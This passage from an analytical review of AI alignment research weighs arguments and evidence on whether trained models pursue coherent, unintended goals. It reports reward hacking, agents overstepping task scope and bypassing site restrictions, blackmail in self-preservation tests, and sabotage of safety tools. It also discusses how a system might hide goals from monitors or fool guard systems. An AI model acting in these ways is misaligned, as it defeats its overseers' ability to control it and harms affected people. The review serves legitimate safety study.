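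Another reader objected that the amount of information is a poor measure of importance. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but is irrelevant to safety, while changing the model's goals might take very little information. Byrnes largely agreed, but added that pretraining also shapes goals. For example, a model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat may act on such plans once it has tools.

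The objection about importance seems decisive for questions of risk. Knowing that most of a system's knowledge comes from people doesn't tell us whose ends that knowledge serves. And a system that goes from one success in 10²⁰ attempts to one in three has gained a new ability in practice, whether or not we call the method new. The sources of ability are also hard to separate. As a reader of Byrnes's post suggested, developers can have a person give hints until the model solves a problem, remove the hints, and train the model on the result, so that it learns to imitate an answer that it and the person found together.

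### Imitation or consequentialism

Byrnes had made a broader argument about the future in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and by "ruthless" Byrnes means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it helps, with no concern for whether anyone lives or dies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that could build innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, would do things that random actions would almost never achieve. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
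2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled people, or it may be *consequentialist*, meaning that it wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out.
4. Superintelligence will therefore need consequentialism, whether it develops from language models or from a different kind of AI.
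5. Consequentialist AI is ruthless by default, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

For step 5, Byrnes appeals to the experience of people who built reinforcement-learning agents and planners before language models became dominant. Such systems use any method they find that raises their score. As with LeCun's planning agent, a system given the objective "it's good if the human is happy" has a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

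Step 3 rests on a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented language, science and industry without any outside training data. Byrnes thinks language models could not do the same, because they would struggle to use whole new fields of knowledge that existed only in their context. They would have to keep updating their weights, and something would have to select which new ideas to learn. If the models kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. If they kept what worked, that test would act as an objective, and after enough updates it would outweigh everything they had learned from people.

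Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly not ruthless, because the people they imitate mostly aren't either. He worries that *continual learning*, meaning training that goes on while a system is in use, could gradually turn an imitator into a consequentialist, even if nobody replaced the original model.

### Planners that keep human aims

People are the obvious counterexample to step 5. They pursue goals well enough to build a civilization, yet most of them care about others. Byrnes again attributes this to innate social drives, which AI designers don't know how to reproduce. But an imitator might learn something similar from its data. Several readers of the February essay argued that a system built from a model of human behaviour could become a capable planner with roughly human aims, much as a good scientist or entrepreneur pursues ambitious goals but rules out some ways of reaching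 them.

One of them thought it more than 50% likely that developers could preserve such a character, at least up to human-level AI. Developers could keep training the character throughout continual learning, so that this training's share of the updates never shrinks to zero. The system could also judge new lessons by its existing values, just as a person can learn that flattery wins promotions without becoming a flatterer.

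Byrnes replied that the readers had not explained where the training data for endless updates would come from. That is a fair question, but both sides have to answer it. If designers can choose a test for whether an idea works, they can also choose one for whether the system acted decently and use both, although the second test is much easier to fool.

Another reader suggested that social pressure could produce real concern for others. Pretending to care about friends is hard work and people often see through it, so evolution may have favoured people who did care. AI systems could also judge one another's behaviour during training, and developers can observe an AI far more closely than people can observe each other. Byrnes answered that a sufficiently capable ruthless planner can imitate any act of kindness for as long as doing so serves its goals. Selecting for good behaviour would then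 not favour real kindness over a convincing imitation. If developers could read the system's thoughts, they could catch the imitation, but training against what they found might only teach the system to hide it.

Whether pretence is harder than sincerity is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how capable the system is compared with its judges. The claim in step 2 is also weaker than it looks. When a reader asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes said that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it. That is evidence about known methods, but most real systems already mix the two, and the argument doesn't show why a mixture must become purely consequentialist. It makes a good case that pressure towards ruthlessness grows with the amount of learning from results, but doesn't establish that this pressure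 always makes a system ruthless.

### Mathematics as a test of the limits of human data

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. These results test how far such systems can go beyond their data. In October, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with the model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long in the proof language Lean, probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

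OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about how they trained the models behind these results. The best public clue concerns an earlier OpenAI model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes an OpenAI researcher who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when the model is used. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team told Sequoia Capital that they had applied reinforcement learning to tasks whose results are hard to check, and had not used formal proof-checking tools. The 2026 models may well have had more training of this kind, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of their success came from it.

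Even the human contribution can be hard to determine. A reader's post on *anaguma's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, relays an account by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. He and Alpöge had spent a year on the Navier-Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex. When OpenAI researchers told him that an internal model had solved the problem, Buckmaster asked whether it had been able to learn from those drafts. If it had, the step beyond human data was smaller than it appeared. The Riemann proof was also a collaboration. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

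These results refute the idea that a system pretrained on human text can only repeat or slightly vary what people have done. They don't refute a narrower version of Byrnes's claim. In July he argued that mathematicians could quickly understand AI results such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about pairs of points in a plane, using concepts they already had. In his view, learning such a result is more like hearing someone's name than like spending years mastering a new field. He saw nothing in language models comparable to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72 hours of playing against itself.

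A proof of 17 million lines is a harder case, since it may contain ideas that people will take a long time to extract. But in mathematics, as in Go, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Running a company for ten years gives slower and less reliable feedback. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), published on December 4, Byrnes wrote that his main worry is the same as in 2019: a learning algorithm, like the brain's, that is different from and more powerful than language models.

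The narrower claim matters less to the argument about danger than it may seem. A system that contributes a crucial step to proving the Riemann hypothesis meets the search premise, even if it couldn't build a civilization in a sealed box.

### What a system learns to want from reward

Alex Turner, who led the 2019 work on optimal policies and power, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system to get reward would not usually produce a *reward optimizer*. He defines this as a system that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. A robot trained to get pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose having its reward button pressed over getting a pizza. Reward changes the weights by strengthening whatever calculations led to it, and those calculations may be about pizza rather than reward.

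Turner's essay covers methods such as policy gradients, which don't plan in a model of the world. Critics reply that such methods can still produce a network that plans internally. For example, the transformer trained by algorithm distillation improved its reward, though it was trained only to imitate. So a simple training rule doesn't guarantee that the finished system ignores reward. But this reply shows only that training can produce a reward optimizer, and Turner's main point is that reinforcement learning doesn't do so by definition.

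Many people thought Turner had been proved wrong because later models often cheat on tests. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner replies that cheating on tests is different from wanting reward. A model that copies the expected results into a program has found an unintended way of passing the tests, but it hasn't tried to change its reward. When an Anthropic experiment gave Claude gradually increasing opportunities to misbehave, Claude modified its own reward function in just 8 of 33,000 trials.

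A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, the same defence posted on LessWrong, doubted that the distinction is a natural one. If a model's task is to make some function return a low number, tampering with the function could count as either. Turner acknowledges that what a model writes doesn't establish its motive. A model that mentions reward may be pursuing it for its own sake, or may only be using the word to mean doing well.

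Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. He had assumed that a system would form its main goals before it learned about reward, as children come to value their friends before learning about the brain. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a desire for it. Some of that text also describes advanced AI systems as seeking reward, and the models might come to do the same. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has published criteria for deciding whether he was wrong. One is that a system chooses reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time in varied situations.

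Turner is right that we can't infer a system's goals from its reward function. This makes it less likely that a system will seize control of its reward and defend it forever, but it does little to weaken the misfit premise. A system whose goal is to make every test pass, by whatever means, isn't pursuing reward in Turner's sense, but its goal is still one its developers did not intend.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

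Cohen and Hutter argue that pure imitators are probably safe. Cohen and colleagues found that penalizing a reward-seeker for drifting away from an imitator doesn't necessarily keep it safe too, because the imitator only approximates the people it learned from.

Suppose people never press a certain button, but an imitator can't rule out that they would, so it gives pressing a probability of 1%. A reward-seeker that also presses it 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

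Their theorem extends this to long plans. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every program that could explain people's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For every program that predicts what people do, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on seeks reward as effectively as possible. Both fit the data equally well until the event, so if the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

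A reward-seeker can therefore wait for the event and then switch, which adds about Δ bits of divergence once. If Δ is 100, a limit of 100 bits over the system's whole life is too loose. So is a limit of 0.001 bits per action, because it allows 1,000 bits over a million actions. More data from people hardly helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened. Simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

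Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a model that had only been pretrained, served as both the student and the imitator. The teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but the researchers limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 *nats* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment-scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher's first few silences used up much of the 20 nats, but after them Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

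A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained model a better teacher than the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time.

The experiment supports part of the theory. It shows that a reward-seeker with only a small allowance for drift can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't show that seizing control is simple in this sense, and the behaviour it produced, silence, is far from catastrophic. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody can build. Still, the result undermines the hope that a drift penalty will carry an imitator's safety over to systems trained from it.

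They propose measuring the reward-seeker's drift from the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which asks for help when it is unsure. That imitator almost certainly never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so a system that stays within a given divergence from the imitator also stays within that divergence from the demonstrator. The reward-seeker would therefore never press the button if people never would. But no practical version of this imitator exists yet, and Cohen and colleagues accept that using it would limit how far the system could surpass people.

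### Keeping to prediction

Yoshua Bengio, one of Cohen's co-authors, has proposed leaving reward out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues describe *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data. Another answers questions by averaging these theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is, so its answers are uncertain where plausible theories disagree. It is meant to estimate what is true, whereas a language model estimates what a person would say.

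People could use such a system for research, or as a guard on other AI systems. Suppose an agent proposes an action. A theory with a probability of 95% gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and a theory with a probability of 5% gives a 40% chance. The weighted average is 2.1%, so a guard with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the risk is below the limit under the more probable theory. Giving some weight to unlikely possibilities makes a Bayesian imitator a poor restraint on a reward-seeker, but it makes a Bayesian guard more careful, because an unlikely possibility of harm can lead the guard to block an action.

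Turner attributes to Bengio the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition, and he objects to this part of the motivation for Scientist AI. But the case for the proposal needs only the weaker claim that training on results often gives systems goals nobody intended.

A more practical objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which of a thousand plans is most likely to make a company profitable, carry out that plan, report the results and ask again. The loop as a whole then pursues profit and can find new ways to make it, even though the predictor itself has no goal. Whether the system remains only a predictor therefore depends on how people use it, and companies have strong reasons to build the loop.

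Byrnes's argument raises a doubt about ability. A system that makes discoveries has to choose which theories to explore and which experiments to run. Choosing theories by how well they fit the data is a search, but like the search in an Energy-Based Transformer, it gives the system no reason to change the world. But experiments have effects outside the computer, so a system that selects them for their results is already acting on the world. Designers could leave the choice of experiments to people, but research would be slower.

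Another problem is that an agent searching for profitable plans the guard will accept tends to find the ones whose danger the guard has underestimated, just as LeCun's planner would find errors in its cost function. Averaging over many theories makes such errors rarer, but it can't help with a danger that none of the theories includes.

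## How coherently trained language models pursue goals

Developers have trained many language models by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, so researchers can check some premises of the expected-utility argument on real systems. The coherence premise is the easiest to test, because we can give a model the same task many times and compare what it does. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this method to study failures. A model should fail in the same way each time if it competently pursues the wrong goal, and in different ways if it has no stable goal.

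### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose a model writes a program many times, and three automatic tests check each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the right result on every test is 1.

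| | Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Test 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Test 3 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| All three | | 1.26 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 21% |

Error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. For a single pass-or-fail test, it is the pass rate. For several tests, it is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that an earlier attempt failed.

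### Longer tasks and larger models

The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They usually attempted each question at least 30 times. They answered difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and tried to fix real software problems from SWE-bench, where automatic tests check the result. They also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. In all three settings, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took.

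Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer attempts at the same GPQA question or SWE-bench task. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although shorter and longer attempts succeeded about equally often.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests this could still be due to the questions. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could end at any of them. If so, we can learn less about the models from the result, but it would still be a reason to expect inconsistent errors on long tasks.

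The safety questions provide weaker evidence because the results were noisier and, for the multiple-choice versions, the paper shows only the sets of questions with noticeable trends. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to survive, but the researchers chose the example because its variance was among the highest.

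Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. As Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion weights, they made fewer errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

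Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent, because it reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. On Test 2 above, averaging five attempts would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 50% to 17%. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts.

The paper also reports an older survey that directly tested the coherence premise. Five people ranked 60 animals, famous people, AI models and organizations by intelligence. Six others ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. These rankings are the opinions of 11 people, and they may partly reflect how complicated an entity's aims are. Google, for example, has many aims where a thermostat has one simple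 one, but it could still pursue them without working against itself.

### Transformers that copied an optimizer

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimizes

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b).

Here x is a list of four numbers, b is the point where f is lowest, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl around it. A has a *condition number* of 50, which means that the bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The downhill direction therefore often points across the valley instead of along it towards the minimum. The experiment went as follows:

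1. The program started from 20,000 random points and took 4,096 steps downhill from each, with every step 0.005 long.
2. The researchers wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. They trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict each step from the current position.
3. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, continuing every time from wherever its last step had taken it.

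Larger transformers followed the program's path for longer and ended closer to the minimum. Bias and variance both shrank with size, but bias shrank much faster. Suppose the minimum is at 0 on a line. A small model that ends at 3 and 5 in two runs has an error of 17, of which 16 is bias and 1 is variance. A larger model that ends at −0.5 and 0.7 has an error of 0.37, of which 0.36 is variance. The larger model is much better at minimizing f, but its error-incoherence is 97%, compared with 6% for the small model.

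Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not a different goal. This seems right, because the paper describes the experiment as having a single objective, so the training data contained no other goal for a model to learn. In the maze with red doors, by contrast, two goals fit the training data equally well.

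The experiment is more informative about imitation, because training graded each step separately. Small mistakes could therefore accumulate, as they do when a model learns to drive by imitation. Rewarding the transformer for its final position would have directly encouraged it to correct them.

### Whether inconsistent errors rule out goals

Hägele and colleagues argue that we should expect inconsistency because language models, before reinforcement learning, are *dynamical systems* and not optimizers. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes according to a rule, as a model's state does with each token it writes. A system chosen at random from all possible dynamical systems has zero probability of being one that optimizes a fixed loss. Developers therefore have to train a model to act as an optimizer, just as they have to train it to do what people intend.

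RobertM replied that systems that write grammatical English are equally rare, yet training produces them. One of the paper's authors agreed and said the point was that nearly every useful property takes work. The argument is then a reason not to assume that goal pursuit will appear without work, but it doesn't show that goal pursuit will be hard to get. Companies are working hard to build models that can complete long tasks.

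Critics also deny that variance is evidence against goals. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, so the player's moves vary from game to game even though the goal is always to win. RobertM points out that a system that hides its goals would behave well while researchers measured it. Its errors then would be ordinary mistakes, and could be as inconsistent as another system's. The authors answered that deception counts as bias because it consistently leads to an unwanted result. That is true once the system acts on its hidden goal, but researchers would be measuring it before then.

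One reader of the post gave a better reason to take the result seriously. If models became highly competent before their goals became reliable, many of their failures should be consistent, because the models would be skilfully pursuing the wrong thing. Mostly inconsistent failures are some evidence that models don't develop in this order, though the reader called it extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems.

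The authors accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion because they had measured only whether errors are consistent across attempts. Their revised summary uses the term "error incoherence" and notes that the models date from the summer of 2025. Another post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even this narrower quantity combines failures with different causes and remedies.

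The paper's tasks, however, had clear right answers, so the researchers think the training objectives matched what people wanted. A more capable model will pursue a wrong objective more accurately, and they worry that this part of the bias would dominate as the other errors disappear. They therefore recommend more work on badly specified goals and on *reward hacking*, which means cheating to pass a task's checks without doing what its designers intended.

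### Preferences between described outcomes

Another way to test coherence is to ask models what they prefer. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made 23 language models choose between pairs of these outcomes, repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

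They then gave every outcome x a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the model's choices. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, this probability is 76%.

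Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities described their choices better. Among the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas 25% would be circular if the model chose at random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and they report that some models valued their own existence above human well-being.

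This supports only part of the coherence premise. A consistent ranking shows that the model answers by a consistent standard, but it doesn't tell us whether the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant they sound would also have no circular preferences.

A good fit also doesn't rule out preferential gaps, like the one between Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album. Unlike an ordinary utility function, the bell curves can represent such a gap if the album has a huge variance and the egg has a tiny one, with or without the extra dollar. The best evidence against such gaps is the separate finding that larger models are more decisive, since a model with a gap would keep choosing each option about half the time.

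These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hägele and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues combine many answers to a short question, which averages out the variation that error-incoherence measures. Suppose a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z 60% of the time each. Its majority preferences are transitive, but it goes against them in two out of five choices. A single answer can be unstable, as Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected show. Developers can also change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

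### Agents that leave the scope of a task

A model's actions with tools are better evidence of its goals than its stated preferences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

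If we count staying within the scope as a pass, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or 79%. The failures look mostly random by that measure, because another attempt would probably have stayed within the scope. The model could still have pursued the data persistently within a single run. Variation between runs is useful for estimating how often a model goes wrong, but much less useful for judging how purposefully it acts when it does.

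In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

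These incidents support the search premise, because when a restriction blocked the obvious route, the models found another that their developers had not intended. The outcome premise has more limited support. Anthropic assessed a different set of cybersecurity incidents and found that the models never stopped working on their assigned exercises, didn't hide evidence of their actions, and in some cases tried to stop the task. This looks like a strong push to finish the present task, without a lasting goal beyond it.

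A goal that ends with the task can still be dangerous. Anthropic's researchers edited one Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

Anthropic has also published case studies that fit the outcome premise better. In these, a model acts against a user's instructions for reasons of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Protecting another model is an aim about the state of the world, and it could last beyond a single task. The case studies show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't show how common it is.

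### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages them over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. For example, one agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

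The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
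| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The highest rate of cheating is almost 80 times the lowest, although developers generally build such models with the same broad methods, pretraining and reinforcement learning. How often a model cheats must therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks, rewards and further training, and companies disclose little about these.

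A low rate in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers AISI's results on cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants detectable opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that a program can recognize when a model takes one.

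The context can change cheating rates as much as the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what agents saw of their teammates' work in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record marked the teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

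Such agents could be imitating their teammates or learning from them what gets work accepted. Vaid separated these explanations by changing only whether the cheat was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, but most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to copy a rejected method. Imitation therefore seems to explain much of the effect, and acceptance adds to it.

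The habit also carried over to other tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This fits better with a model that imitates different behaviour in different contexts than with one that has a fixed goal and a fixed willingness to break rules for it.

### Which kind of learning is responsible

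Every leading model in these studies learned in several ways, so we can't tell from its behaviour what one kind of learning does alone. Developers have still traced some bad behaviour to a particular stage of training, though not always to the same stage.

In one set of tests, Claude resorted to blackmail. Anthropic believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If this is right, a model can act to preserve itself because it imitates characters who do, without reasoning that survival would help it achieve another goal. The blackmail would be just as harmful, but the convergence premise would not explain it.

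Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking point to reinforcement learning instead. In a November 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model on real coding environments used in developing Claude. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training also went on to more serious misbehaviour.

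Even these experiments don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because pretraining may determine how a model generalizes from cheating. If a model was pretrained on many stories about dishonest people, rewarding it for cheating may teach it to play a dishonest character, whereas a model without that background might learn only a trick for passing tests.

The small transformers that copied an optimizer come closest to a pure case, since they learned only by imitation, but they had one task and nothing to gain by cheating. In a more useful experiment, researchers could train some copies of one pretrained language model on demonstrations of a set of tasks and other copies on rewards for the same tasks, until both groups were equally capable. They could then block the usual way of completing a task and compare how often each group broke a rule to get around the obstacle.
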